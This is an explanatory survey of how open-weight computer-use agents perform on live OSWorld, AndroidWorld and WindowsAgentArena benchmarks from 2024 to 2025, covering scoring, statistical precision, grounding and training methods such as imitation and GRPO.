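# Open-weight agents on live operating-system benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

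## How the three benchmarks run and score an agent

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer or phone by receiving images of the screen and outputting clicks, taps and keystrokes. Researchers test these agents on live benchmarks, where the agent works inside a running operating system and a program then checks whether it produced the requested result. Many older tests compared each action with a recorded human demonstration, so an agent lost credit for reaching the goal by another valid route. Three of the live benchmarks appeared in 2024. OSWorld runs a Linux desktop, AndroidWorld a phone, and WindowsAgentArena a Windows desktop.

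An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run, whatever the licence. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Each checkpoint, or saved set of weights, is classified separately. Developers sometimes test a larger or later checkpoint than the one they release, and a score from the unreleased checkpoint is not an open-weight result, even if the two models share a name.

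These agents use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. That text includes the agent's action, such as a line of code that clicks at a given point. Most teams start with a released model, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and train it further on computer use. The released model is called the agent's backbone. A program called the harness feeds the model screenshots, keeps its history and executes its actions.

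A score depends on both the model and the harness. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWORLD*, dropped their first harness after it reached a success rate of only 2.79% from screenshots. They attributed the low rate partly to the lack of a record of earlier steps, and switched to a harness that gives the model the three most recent observations and actions.

An end-to-end agent is a single model that reads the screen, decides what to do and outputs the action. A composite agent splits this work, usually between a planner and a grounding model, which turns an intention such as "press Save" into screen coordinates. The benchmark's official website, *OSWorld*, calls composite agents "agentic frameworks" and notes that the planner is commonly one of OpenAI's GPT models. It divides single models into general ones, which can also hold a conversation or write code, and specialized ones, which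 developers train only for computer use. One entry in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) pairs the framework Agent S2.5 with o3, a closed OpenAI model. Even if the grounding model in such a pair were downloadable, the score would not count as an open-weight result, because a closed model still does the planning.

### One OSWorld task from start to finish

OSWorld's main set contains 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, of which 268 involve a single application and 101 require several. The applications are the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email client, the VLC media player, the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP and the LibreOffice programs for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Xie and colleagues took most requests from forums, tutorials and software guides, and nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours turning them into tasks that a program can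 set up and grade.

For example, an OSWorld task might ask the agent to copy an image from the desktop into an open document at the cursor. To begin the run, OSWorld's control program reads a configuration file, starts a virtual machine (a complete simulated computer running inside another one) and restores a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the machine's whole state. Restoring the snapshot removes any changes an earlier agent made. The virtual machine also keeps the agent from damaging the host computer.

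The control program then loads the files into the machine, opens the document in LibreOffice Writer and presses the down arrow eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line. In early versions of OSWorld, the program sometimes pressed the keys before Writer had finished loading, which broke the task before the agent took its first step. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, fixed this and some 300 other reported problems in the July 2025 revision, OSWorld-Verified.

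The agent starts only at this point, when the harness passes it the instruction and a screenshot of 1920 × 1080 pixels. The agent outputs an action as Python code for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. For example, click(300, 540) clicks at that point on the screen, and hotkey('ctrl', 'c') copies whatever is selected. The virtual machine executes the code, the harness passes back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. The benchmark doesn't prescribe a method, so an agent could insert the image through Writer's menus or copy and paste it from the file manager.

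The agent's three remaining actions are special outputs. It uses WAIT to let a slow page or program catch up, DONE to declare the task finished, and FAIL to declare it impossible. The episode ends at DONE, at FAIL, or at the step limit, the maximum number of actions the agent may take.

The control program then prepares the machine for inspection, for example by saving the open file, and copies out the relevant evidence. A task-specific script examines that evidence. For Writer tasks, it usually compares the finished document with a reference copy or checks a single property such as page style. For a task that involves deleting Amazon's tracking data, it reads the browser's stored cookies. The 369 tasks use 134 evaluation functions.

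Xie and colleagues formalize this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. The computer is in some state s, and the agent receives only an observation o of it, such as a screenshot. The agent outputs an action a, and a transition function T: S × A → S gives the next state. A reward function R: S × A → [0, 1] assigns a reward only at the end. Partial observability matters because the grading script may depend on things a screenshot does not show, such as unsaved changes in a hidden window or a setting three menus deep.

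The success rate is the average reward across tasks. This is roughly the share of tasks whose final state passes the check, but some scripts give partial credit.

Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible by design, typically because the user asks for a feature the software lacks. The agent earns the reward on these by outputting FAIL. An agent that immediately output FAIL on every task would therefore score 8.1%, which is a useful baseline for judging very low scores.

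Eight more tasks depend on Google Drive, where Google's security checks can block the set-up even if the tester follows the instructions. Under OSWorld's guide, testers can either configure these eight by hand and run all 369 tasks or leave them out and run 361, and they should state which set they used. If a tester counts the eight without fixing them, the agent's score can drop by up to 2.2 percentage points.

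The step limit affects scores more. The original OSWorld experiments allowed 15 steps, while Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists entries with limits of 15, 50 and 100 together. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld task by task, the median task needs six elementary actions (a click, a text entry or a keyboard command), but about 12% need more than 20 and 5% need more than 50. An agent that performs one elementary action per step cannot finish those longer tasks in 15 steps, however capable it is. A higher limit also gives an agent room to notice and undo a mistake. In XLANG Lab's July 2025 reruns on OSWorld-Verified, o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on the step limit.

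The amount an agent can do in one step also varies. The action is Python code, so it may contain a loop that presses a key fifty times.

### AndroidWorld and WindowsAgentArena

AndroidWorld uses the same loop but creates its tasks differently. *ANDROIDWORLD* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) describes 116 tasks across 20 apps, including a calendar, a note-taking app, an expense tracker and the phone's settings. Each task is a template with blanks that the benchmark fills in at random at the start of the run. In one task, the agent has to send a text message, and the blanks are the phone number and the wording. A number called the seed controls the random choices, so another tester can reproduce the same tasks by reusing the seed. Agents tested with different seeds get the same 116 templates with different details.

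The phone is an emulated Pixel 6 running Android 13. The benchmark sets the phone's clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 at the start of every task, so that "this week" always refers to the same days. Grading relies mostly on data stored on the phone rather than on what the screen shows. For the text-message task, a script checks the phone's message database for an entry with the right number and text. For an expense, it checks the app's database for the new row. Other tasks require the agent to report information, such as the number of runs recorded that week, and its answer must match the expected one. An agent can earn half credit on tasks that combine two goals.

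Each AndroidWorld task has its own step limit, typically about twice the number of steps that human annotators needed. The limit is 10 steps for taking a photo and 78 for merging three notes into one. This makes AndroidWorld scores easier to compare with one another than OSWorld scores, provided that testers don't change the limits.

For WindowsAgentArena, Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024, *WINDOWS AGENTARENA*) assembled 154 tasks in 11 programs on Windows 11. They adapted about two thirds of them from OSWorld, changing file paths, commands and grading scripts to suit Windows, and wrote the rest from scratch for programs such as File Explorer, Paint and the Clock app. The office tasks still use LibreOffice, not Microsoft Office. Given this overlap, an agent that does well on OSWorld will probably do fairly well here too, so good scores on both are weaker evidence of breadth than good scores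 on two unrelated benchmarks would be.

Bonatti and colleagues print one short task file in full. The instruction asks the agent to make the desktop the folder where VLC stores its recordings. The set-up section launches VLC and clicks once in the middle of the screen. The evaluation section names a function that checks, after the episode, whether the recording path in VLC's configuration file matches the desktop's path. As in OSWorld, some tasks are impossible and the agent must recognise them. The benchmark's main practical advance was speed. It spreads its tasks over many cloud machines, which cuts a full evaluation from many hours to as little as 20 minutes.

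The papers also report human success rates of 72.36% on OSWorld, 80.0% on AndroidWorld and 74.5% on WindowsAgentArena.

### Screenshots, accessibility trees and code

All three benchmarks let the tester choose whether the agent receives a screenshot, which is closest to what a person has, or the accessibility tree, a structured list of interface elements that the operating system maintains for tools such as screen readers. The tree gives the name, type and position of each button or text field. Grounding then largely means copying coordinates from the list, whereas a model given only a screenshot must locate the button in the image.

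On a Linux desktop, the raw accessibility tree can run to millions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so Xie and colleagues filter it down to the visible elements and a few of their attributes. Some applications describe their controls badly in the tree or leave them out. On Windows, reading the tree can take from a few seconds to several minutes, according to Bonatti and colleagues.

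Testers can also supply both, or use Set-of-Marks, which draws a numbered box around each element in the screenshot so that the agent can give a number instead of coordinates.

The choice of input can double a score or lower it. On the original OSWorld in 2024, with 15 steps, OpenAI's GPT-4V completed 5.26% of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% with the accessibility tree added, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision fell from 5.80% to 3.48%. On AndroidWorld in the same year, under that benchmark's per-task limits, Rawles and colleagues got 30.6% from GPT-4 Turbo with the tree alone and 25.4% with numbered screenshots. These are closed models, but for open-weight agents too, scores from screenshots alone and scores obtained with the tree come from somewhat different tests. Xie and colleagues regard screenshots alone as the right setting in the long run because it does not depend on the quality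 of the tree each application provides.

The actions an agent may output matter as much. The benchmarks are meant to test how well it operates a graphical interface, but it can also do some of the work by typing commands in a terminal. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks can be done with a terminal alone, and that in a further 30% the agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, a task might ask the agent to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would scroll, select and copy, but an agent with code execution can find out which file is open and run a few lines of Python on it. The grading script inspects only the final state, so it awards full marks for either method.

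Agents whose harness includes a code tool score considerably higher on OSWorld's official leaderboard than agents restricted to the graphical interface, according to Epoch AI. A script is the better method for someone who wants a spreadsheet filled, but the score then overstates the model's ability to work an unfamiliar program that offers no such shortcut. Agents without a code tool can still run code by opening a terminal window and typing. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from Anthropic, installing Python spreadsheet libraries in a harness without a code tool.

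The other two benchmarks have similar shortcuts. WindowsAgentArena accepts free-form Python and offers ready-made functions that open a program or switch windows in one call. AndroidWorld has an action that opens any app by name, plus a few direct functions for tasks like sending a text message.

### How precise a score is

A success rate measured on a few hundred tasks carries sampling error. Suppose the tasks are drawn independently from a large population of similar tasks, and the agent passes a share p of that population. Each pass-or-fail result then has variance p(1 − p), so the success rate over n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 2.6 percentage points at p = 0.5 and n = 369, and 3.7 points at p = 0.8 and n = 116.

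| Benchmark | Tasks | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 369 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| WindowsAgentArena | 154 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| AndroidWorld | 116 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

*Standard error of a success rate, in percentage points. Running OSWorld with 361 tasks changes the figures by less than 0.1.*

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the score. An OSWorld score of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 45% and 55%, and an AndroidWorld score of 80% with one between about 73% and 87%. Partial credit does not widen these intervals, because a reward between 0 and 1 never has a larger variance than a pass-or-fail result with the same average.

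The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample, which they are not. Xie and colleagues chose theirs for popularity, usefulness and variety, thought up many of the multi-application tasks themselves and took 84 from other benchmarks, so it is hard to say what population the set represents. If we care only about these particular tasks, the remaining uncertainty is whether the agent would get the same result on another run, and this uncertainty is smaller. If the agent passes task i with probability pᵢ, the variance of the overall score is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n², which cannot exceed p(1 − p)/n and is zero if every task either always passes or always fails. Neither calculation accounts for errors in the tasks or grading scripts.

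AndroidWorld offers a rough check on these numbers because a new seed changes the details of every task. In 2024, Rawles and colleagues ran one agent, GPT-4 Turbo with the accessibility tree, under three seeds and obtained success rates of 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. The standard deviation of the three is 3.7 points, and the formula gives 4.2 at their average success rate. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably, but the two figures are of the same order of magnitude. Some of the variation has a simple cause. In the expense app, some categories are visible at once and others appear only after a sideways scroll that the agent never discovered, so whether it could complete the task depended on the seed.

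Comparing agents requires more care than reading a single score. If two agents both score around 50% on 369 tasks and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. In practice, both agents attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones, which makes the comparison more precise. If they disagree on a fifth of the tasks and have equal true success rates, the standard error drops to 2.3 points. Calculating this smaller error requires task-by-task results, so readers who have only the two total scores must use the 3.7-point figure.

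## 2024: open models complete at most about one desktop task in ten

In the first OSWorld results, from spring 2024, no open-weight model completed more than 3% of the tasks. Xie and colleagues tested three such models: Mixtral-8x7B from the French company Mistral, Llama-3-70B from Meta, and CogAgent from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The best model overall, OpenAI's closed GPT-4, completed 12.24%.

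| Model | Weights | Input | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | open | accessibility tree | 2.98% |
| Llama-3-70B | open | accessibility tree | 1.61% |
| CogAgent | open | screenshot | 1.11% |
| CogAgent | open | screenshot and accessibility tree | 1.32% |
| CogAgent | open | Set-of-Marks | 0.99% |
| GPT-4 | closed | accessibility tree | 12.24% |

*Original OSWorld, 369 tasks, 15 steps, from the May 2024 revision of the paper.*

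Mixtral and Llama-3 process only text, so they worked from the accessibility tree. CogAgent, the only open-weight model in the test that could work from screenshots, completed about four of the 369 tasks. Adding the tree to the screenshots changed CogAgent's total by about one task but more than doubled GPT-4V's score. Alibaba's closed Qwen-Max reached 6.87% with the tree.

All the open-weight scores are below the 8.1% that an agent would earn by outputting FAIL on every task. The differences among them mean little, since the standard error is about 0.9 points for a score of 3% and 0.5 points for a score of 1%. The few successes were concentrated in tasks that are easier for a text model. Mixtral completed 12.5% of the operating-system tasks, where a typed command is often enough, but only about 1% of the office tasks.

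### Why describing a screen was not enough

Open models could already answer questions about images fairly well. In late 2023, CogAgent had the best results of any general-purpose model on nine visual question-answering benchmarks, several of which involve reading documents and charts. But operating a program requires skills that these benchmarks do not test.

Grounding requires exact coordinates, not a description such as "the icon near the top left". *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun et al., 2024) measured this skill separately with ScreenSpot, a set of more than 1,200 instructions about screenshots from phones, desktops and websites. A model passes an item if its click lands inside the right element. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-VL passed 5.2% of the items and the closed GPT-4V passed 16.2%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the low rates to the difference between screens and photographs, which most earlier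 work on grounding had used. Photographs have far less text and far fewer small icons.

Many of the failures on OSWorld came from clicking in the wrong place. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V agents and found misplaced clicks in more than three quarters of them, even where the model had written a detailed and accurate plan in its code comments. A misplaced click could also open a pop-up or an unrelated program, and the agent often could not get back to where it had been.

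These errors compound over a task. Suppose four of the six actions in a median OSWorld task are clicks, each click hits its target with probability q, and the agent never recovers from a miss. The agent completes the task with probability at most q⁴, which is 5% for q = 0.47 and 52% for q = 0.85. This is only a rough guide because real agents can retry a click, use a keyboard shortcut or type a command instead. GPT-4V would score below 0.1% by this calculation, but it scored 5.26% from screenshots.

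Many models also received images too small to read. Qwen-VL took images of 448 × 448 pixels, and some other models took only 224 × 224. Shrinking OSWorld's 1920 × 1080 screen to a 448-pixel square reduces a letter 12 pixels high and 7 wide to about 5 pixels high and 1.6 wide. *CogAgent* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers avoided larger images because of the computation they require. A typical model cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns each patch into a token, so a 224-pixel square yields 256 tokens and a 1,120-pixel square yields 6,400. The model compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. Twenty-five times as many image tokens therefore require about 625 times as many comparisons.

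Even a model that could read the screen had little training on how people use software. Xie and colleagues point out that the web has many captioned pictures but few records of the order in which people click. The existing datasets were also hard to combine. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *OS-ATLAS* that the same action was called a "tap" in phone data and a "click" in desktop data, and that mixing the datasets without standardizing the names made the trained model worse.

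Models also had little knowledge of individual applications. When Xie and colleagues asked an agent to reduce an image's brightness in GIMP, it could not find the right menu and tried things at random until it ran out of steps. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C and treated double-clicking as a way to select a file rather than open it. Xie and colleagues also took 28 tasks on which a GPT-4V agent did relatively well, with a success rate of about 51%, and moved the windows, shrank them or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. The success rate fell by roughly 60% to 80%. These examples all come from closed models. The open-weight models probably had the same weaknesses, but they completed too few tasks for a similar experiment to show much.

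### The first open models trained on interface data

CogAgent scored about 1% even though its developers had already tackled several of these problems. Hong and colleagues started from CogVLM, an open vision-language model, and added a second, smaller image encoder. The main encoder processes a 224-pixel copy of the screen for the general layout, and the smaller one processes a 1,120-pixel copy for the text. They trained the 18-billion-parameter model on 400,000 screenshots of web pages, with 140 million questions and answers linking page elements to their positions. They then added about 2,000 hand-annotated phone and computer screenshots and recorded action sequences from two existing datasets, Mind2Web for websites and AITW for Android.

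The resulting model set records on Mind2Web and AITW, and it ran on OSWorld without a closed model planning for it. The records did not carry over to OSWorld, perhaps because the action sequences came from websites and phones, so LibreOffice and GIMP were largely new to the model. Another possible reason is that Mind2Web and AITW ask only for the next action in a recorded demonstration, so a model can do well on them without dealing with the results of its own mistakes.

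Cheng and colleagues released SeeClick in January 2024. They trained Qwen-VL further on about a million examples, many from 300,000 web pages. A page's HTML gives the text and position of each element, so nobody had to label these examples by hand. The rest were phone screens and ordinary image conversations. This training raised the model's ScreenSpot score from 5.2% to 53.4%, ahead of CogAgent's 47.4%, although SeeClick still received images of only 448 × 448 pixels. For multi-step tasks, they had to train it again on examples from each benchmark. SeeClick's OSWorld score of 9.21% comes from a later test by Wu and colleagues, in which OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o did the planning and SeeClick only supplied the coordinates.

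The next two projects started from better models. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) described a family of open-weight models from Alibaba with about 2, 8 and 72 billion parameters. Qwen2-VL accepts images of any size and merges each block of four patches into one token, so a full OSWorld screenshot takes roughly 2,600 tokens. Its training also included multi-step interface tasks, in which the model received a list of permitted actions, chose one, received the next screenshot and continued until the task was done. The middle-sized version, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 42.9% on ScreenSpot before anyone specialized it for computer use. The larger OS-Atlas model was built on this version, and Aguvis used the same family.

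For OS-Atlas, released in October 2024, Wu and colleagues collected 13 million interface elements from 2.3 million screenshots. Most of the screenshots showed web pages, but 54,000 showed desktop screens, which SeeClick's data had lacked. A program gathered the desktop data by picking elements from the accessibility trees of running computers, acting on them and recording the name and position of everything that appeared. On Linux, the program ran inside OSWorld's own environment, so OS-Atlas trained on the kind of desktop it was later tested on, though not on the test's tasks. This probably helped its score somewhat.

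On OSWorld, Wu and colleagues used OS-Atlas only for grounding. GPT-4o wrote the plan and chose each action, and OS-Atlas replaced GPT-4o's coordinates with its own.

| Planning | Grounding | Date | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5.03% |
| GPT-4o | SeeClick | October 2024 | 9.21% |
| GPT-4o | OS-Atlas-Base-4B | October 2024 | 11.65% |
| GPT-4o | OS-Atlas-Base-7B | October 2024 | 14.63% |
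| GPT-4o | Aguvis-7B | December 2024 | 14.79% |
| Aguvis-72B | Aguvis-72B | December 2024 | 10.26% |

*Original OSWorld, screenshots only. GPT-4o's own score is the 15-step result from Xie and colleagues, and the other runs probably had the same limit.*

The first four rows differ only in the coordinates, so comparing them isolates the effect of grounding fairly well. Better coordinates nearly tripled GPT-4o's success rate, a gain of 9.6 points, which is more than four standard errors.

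However, grounding was not the only problem. With GPT-4o rewording the instructions, OS-Atlas-Base-7B hit 85% of ScreenSpot's targets. By the four-click calculation above, that accuracy would allow a success rate of about 52%, but the model reached only 14.63% on OSWorld. Part of the gap may be because OSWorld's screens are harder than ScreenSpot's, but planning and knowledge of the software must account for much of it. GPT-4o and OS-Atlas together completed only 4% of the spreadsheet tasks and 9% of those that span several applications.

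An open-weight result also required an open model for planning, which *Aguvis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aimed to provide. The team, several of whom had also worked on OSWorld, released the work in December 2024. Training had two stages. The first taught the model grounding on phone and computer screens. The second used trajectories, which are recorded sequences of screens and actions, to teach the model to write out its reasoning before each action. The agent works from screenshots alone.

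The project page for *Aguvis* lists 14.79% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 10.26% for the 72-billion one. The smaller model scored higher because it used GPT-4o as its planner, a combination that the 2025 benchmark *OS-MAP* later tested too. Aguvis-72B worked alone, and its score is the highest in this group for an open-weight model without a closed planner. It is about nine times CogAgent's score and twice what GPT-4o managed alone from screenshots. But its 95% interval is about 7% to 13%, so it is not clearly above the 8.1% an agent would get by always outputting FAIL.

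### Claude's score in October 2024

Two months before Aguvis, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed-weight model and the first commercial one for computer use. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives a success rate of 14.9% on the original OSWorld from screenshots alone, with 15 steps and a 95% interval of 11.3% to 18.5%. According to Anthropic, the next-best screenshot-only system had 7.8%. Claude reached 22% with 50 steps, but Anthropic also improved the prompt for that run, so the extra steps may not account for the whole gain.

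The longer run helped most with office tasks, where the success rate rose from 7.7% to 17.9%, and with VS Code and GIMP, where it rose from 24.5% to 40.8%. On tasks involving several applications, the rate rose only from 7.9% to 10.9%. On the 24 operating-system tasks, it fell from 54.2% to 41.7%, a difference of only three tasks that could easily be chance.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training that seems modest compared with the millions of labelled elements used to train OS-Atlas. Claude learned to count the pixels between the cursor and its target, and practised on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The skill carried over to other software faster than Anthropic's researchers expected, probably because Claude already planned well and knew a good deal about common programs.

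A comparison in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) fits this explanation. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder grounding test built from professional software, Aguvis-72B scored 23.6%, Claude scored 17.1%, and Qwen2-VL-72B, the model Aguvis was trained from, scored 1.6%. Aguvis located small targets better than Claude but completed fewer OSWorld tasks.

Claude was still slow and made frequent mistakes. It could not yet drag or zoom, and it received separate screenshots rather than video, so it could miss brief notifications. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage.

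At 15 steps, Aguvis-72B finished the year 4.6 points behind Claude, a gap of just under two standard errors. To match Claude's 22% at 50 steps, an open-weight model would have had to complete about 43 more tasks than Aguvis-72B did. Matching the human rate of 72.36% would have required another 186 tasks.

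## 2025: trained agents reach about half of OSWorld

During 2025, several teams trained models that could barely operate a desktop to complete close to half of OSWorld's tasks. The clearest example is Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-VL models. On OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps, Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 5.0% of the tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 3.9%. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raised these scores to 45.0% and 34.8% by training both models further on computer use, and the resulting weights are published.

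| Backbone | Before training | Agent | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.0% | OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.9% | OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 10.3% | OpenCUA-A3B | 17.7% |

*OSWorld-Verified, 100 steps, screenshots only. The OpenCUA-72B result dates from October 2025 and the others from July 2025. The scores for OpenCUA-72B and OpenCUA-32B are averages of three runs.*

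The 72-billion-parameter model gained 40 points, or about 14 standard errors. Both Qwen models started below 8.1%, the score an agent would get on the original OSWorld by always outputting FAIL. Kimi-VL-A3B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gained less, but its training was also much shorter.

Wang and colleagues measured single actions as well as whole tasks. They showed each model the screens from 100 recorded Windows and macOS tasks, one at a time, and checked its next action against those that annotators had marked as valid. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 67.0% of the actions right and OpenCUA-32B got 79.1%. At these rates, the models would complete 9% and 24% of six-action tasks if they could not recover from errors. On OSWorld-Verified, with a 15-step limit, they completed 4.4% and 29.7% of tasks. OpenCUA had some advantage in the single-action test because the test tasks came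 from the same collection as its training data, although the team had held these tasks out of training.

More accurate clicking explains only part of the gain. OSWorld-G tests grounding, the ability to locate interface elements, with 564 items from Ubuntu screens. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 46.5% on it, and an OpenCUA agent built on the older Qwen2-VL-7B scored 45.7%. Yet with 100 steps, Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed only 3.9% of OSWorld-Verified, while the OpenCUA agent completed 23.1%. The trained agent must have been better at something other than grounding, such as planning, detecting mistakes or recognising that a task was finished.

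### Learning from recorded sessions

Most of these agents began with imitation, which the papers call supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning. The training data are trajectories. At each recorded step t, the model receives the task, the earlier steps hₜ and the screenshot sₜ. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase

Σ log π_θ(aₜ | task, hₜ, sₜ),

where aₜ is the action in the recording and π_θ is the probability the model assigns to it. The model never has to finish a task itself during this kind of training.

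ByteDance and Tsinghua University released UI-TARS, an end-to-end agent, in January 2025. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) lists online tutorials, public trajectories and the company's own annotations among the training data for UI-TARS and its successor, UI-TARS-1.5. Annotators also corrected errors in trajectories collected earlier. The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, had a second training stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists its score on the original OSWorld as 18.8% after imitation and 24.6% after DPO. The paper gives no step limits, so a longer run may account for some of the difference. On OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, the DPO version reached 24.0% with 15 steps and 27.1% with 100.

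UI-TARS-1.5 followed in April 2025, and ByteDance announced a score of 42.5% on the original OSWorld for a version whose weights it kept private. The downloadable version, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, scored 26.9% on the original OSWorld and 27.4% on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps, so the change of benchmark version does not explain the gap of about 15 points between the two models. Lai and colleagues list UI-TARS-1.5 as proprietary and UI-TARS-1.5-7B as open.

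OpenCUA gives much more detail about how its agent was made. The team wrote a recording program, AgentNet Tool, that runs in the background on an annotator's own computer and captures the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree. The resulting dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks, about 12,000 from Windows and about 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu. The tasks cover more than 140 applications and take 18.6 steps on average. The annotators, mostly students, contractors and crowd workers, worked part-time for six months. Building the dataset cost about $32,000, including generating written reasoning for each task.

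A raw recording can contain thousands of mouse movements and key presses. The software merges them into actions such as a click, a drag or a line of typed text, then pairs each action with a screenshot from just before it. For a click, it uses the last visibly different frame before the mouse began to move. At the moment of the click, the cursor is already over the button, so a model trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the cursor is.

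Recorded actions alone taught the model very little. After training on about 27,000 trajectories of screens and actions, it completed only 4.4% of OSWorld. Wang and colleagues then used Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out the reasoning behind each action, in three stages:

1. Claude compares the screenshots before and after an action and judges whether the action was correct, wrong or redundant.
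2. For a correct action, it writes the reasoning that leads to it, covering what has changed, what remains to be done and why this action comes next. To help Claude identify the target of a click, the software marks the spot in red and adds an enlarged crop.
3. It rewrites vague task descriptions and grades the trajectory as a whole.

The annotators could make mistakes. The model does not train on the wrong actions, but the reasoning for a later step can describe the mistake and how to undo it. Earlier projects required flawless demonstrations, which contain no examples of recovering from mistakes.

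With the full recipe, training on about 27,000 trajectories produced a success rate of 18.5% instead of 4.4%. The recipe also gave the model several past screenshots and added general text to the training data, so the written reasoning explains only part of the gain. In a narrower experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced short Aguvis-style reasoning with longer reasoning that checks for errors, and the success rate rose from 11.5% to 15.3%. That increase is about 1.5 standard errors, so it supports a benefit from the longer reasoning but doesn't establish one. Training on a mixture of short, medium and long explanations also worked better than training on medium ones alone (18.5% against 13.1%).

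The amount of data made a clearer difference. A model trained on 7,000 Ubuntu trajectories completed 9.8% of OSWorld tasks. With 10,000 Ubuntu trajectories and 17,000 from Windows and macOS, it reached 18.5%. These experiments were built on Qwen2-VL-7B, and most probably had a limit of 15 steps. Much of the added data came from operating systems that OSWorld does not test, so the model must have learned things that carry over between systems. Data from the tested system still helped more, as models trained on Ubuntu sessions did better on OSWorld than those trained on Windows and macOS sessions.

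OpenCUA-72B's ten-point lead over OpenCUA-32B reflects more training as well as greater size. Its first training stage used 250 billion tokens, against about 35 billion for the smaller model. The team also added 8,000 trajectories generated by an agent that paired OpenAI's closed o3 with a grounding model called Jedi. OpenCUA-72B runs without o3 or Claude, so its score is an open-weight result, but outsiders cannot recreate the model from open components alone. They also cannot download all the human data. The developers trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter agents on 41,428 trajectories, and Moonshot AI, which annotated the Ubuntu sessions, agreed to release only 5,000 of them.

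The trained agents were also inconsistent. OpenCUA-72B scored 46.1%, 43.9% and 45.1% in three runs with 100 steps, but it succeeded on partly different tasks each time and completed 53% of the tasks in at least one run. With 50 steps, the small agent built on Qwen2-VL-7B completed 20.1% of the tasks in one attempt and 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts. To reopen a closed browser tab, it sometimes pressed Ctrl+Shift+T and sometimes took a much longer route through the history menu. In other runs, it changed the right setting but didn't click "Save".

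### Learning from live attempts

An agent that completes a task in only some attempts already has the necessary skills but uses them unreliably. Imitation is poorly suited to fixing this because recordings of people rarely show the screens an agent reaches after its own mistakes. In online reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks in live software and receives a reward for success. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

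Two of the main projects of 2025, ComputerRL and DART, used versions of an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, every action in that attempt receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄)/σ,

where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over all the steps in the group. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts of equal length and succeeds in two. Then R̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each action in the two successful attempts gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each action in the six failures gets about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the average and the task teaches the agent nothing.

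For each action, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. The update tries to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD,

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Lai and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so raising the probability of a good action by more than 20% brings no further benefit. This limits how far the model moves on the basis of a few attempts. D measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

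The algorithm rewards any pointless clicks in a successful attempt as much as the click that mattered, and when an attempt goes wrong only at the last step, it discourages all the correct steps before it. These errors should partly average out over many attempts, but attempts take a long time. *Efficient Multi-turn RL for GUI Agents via Decoupled Training* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced DART, notes that one OSWorld task can take tens of minutes.

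Early results were modest. *ARPO* (2025) applied GRPO to UI-TARS-1.5-7B in May and reached 29.9% on the original OSWorld with 15 steps, about three points above the score Lai and colleagues list for the model without this training. Reinforcement learning helped a good deal on tasks similar to those in training, but hardly at all on others.

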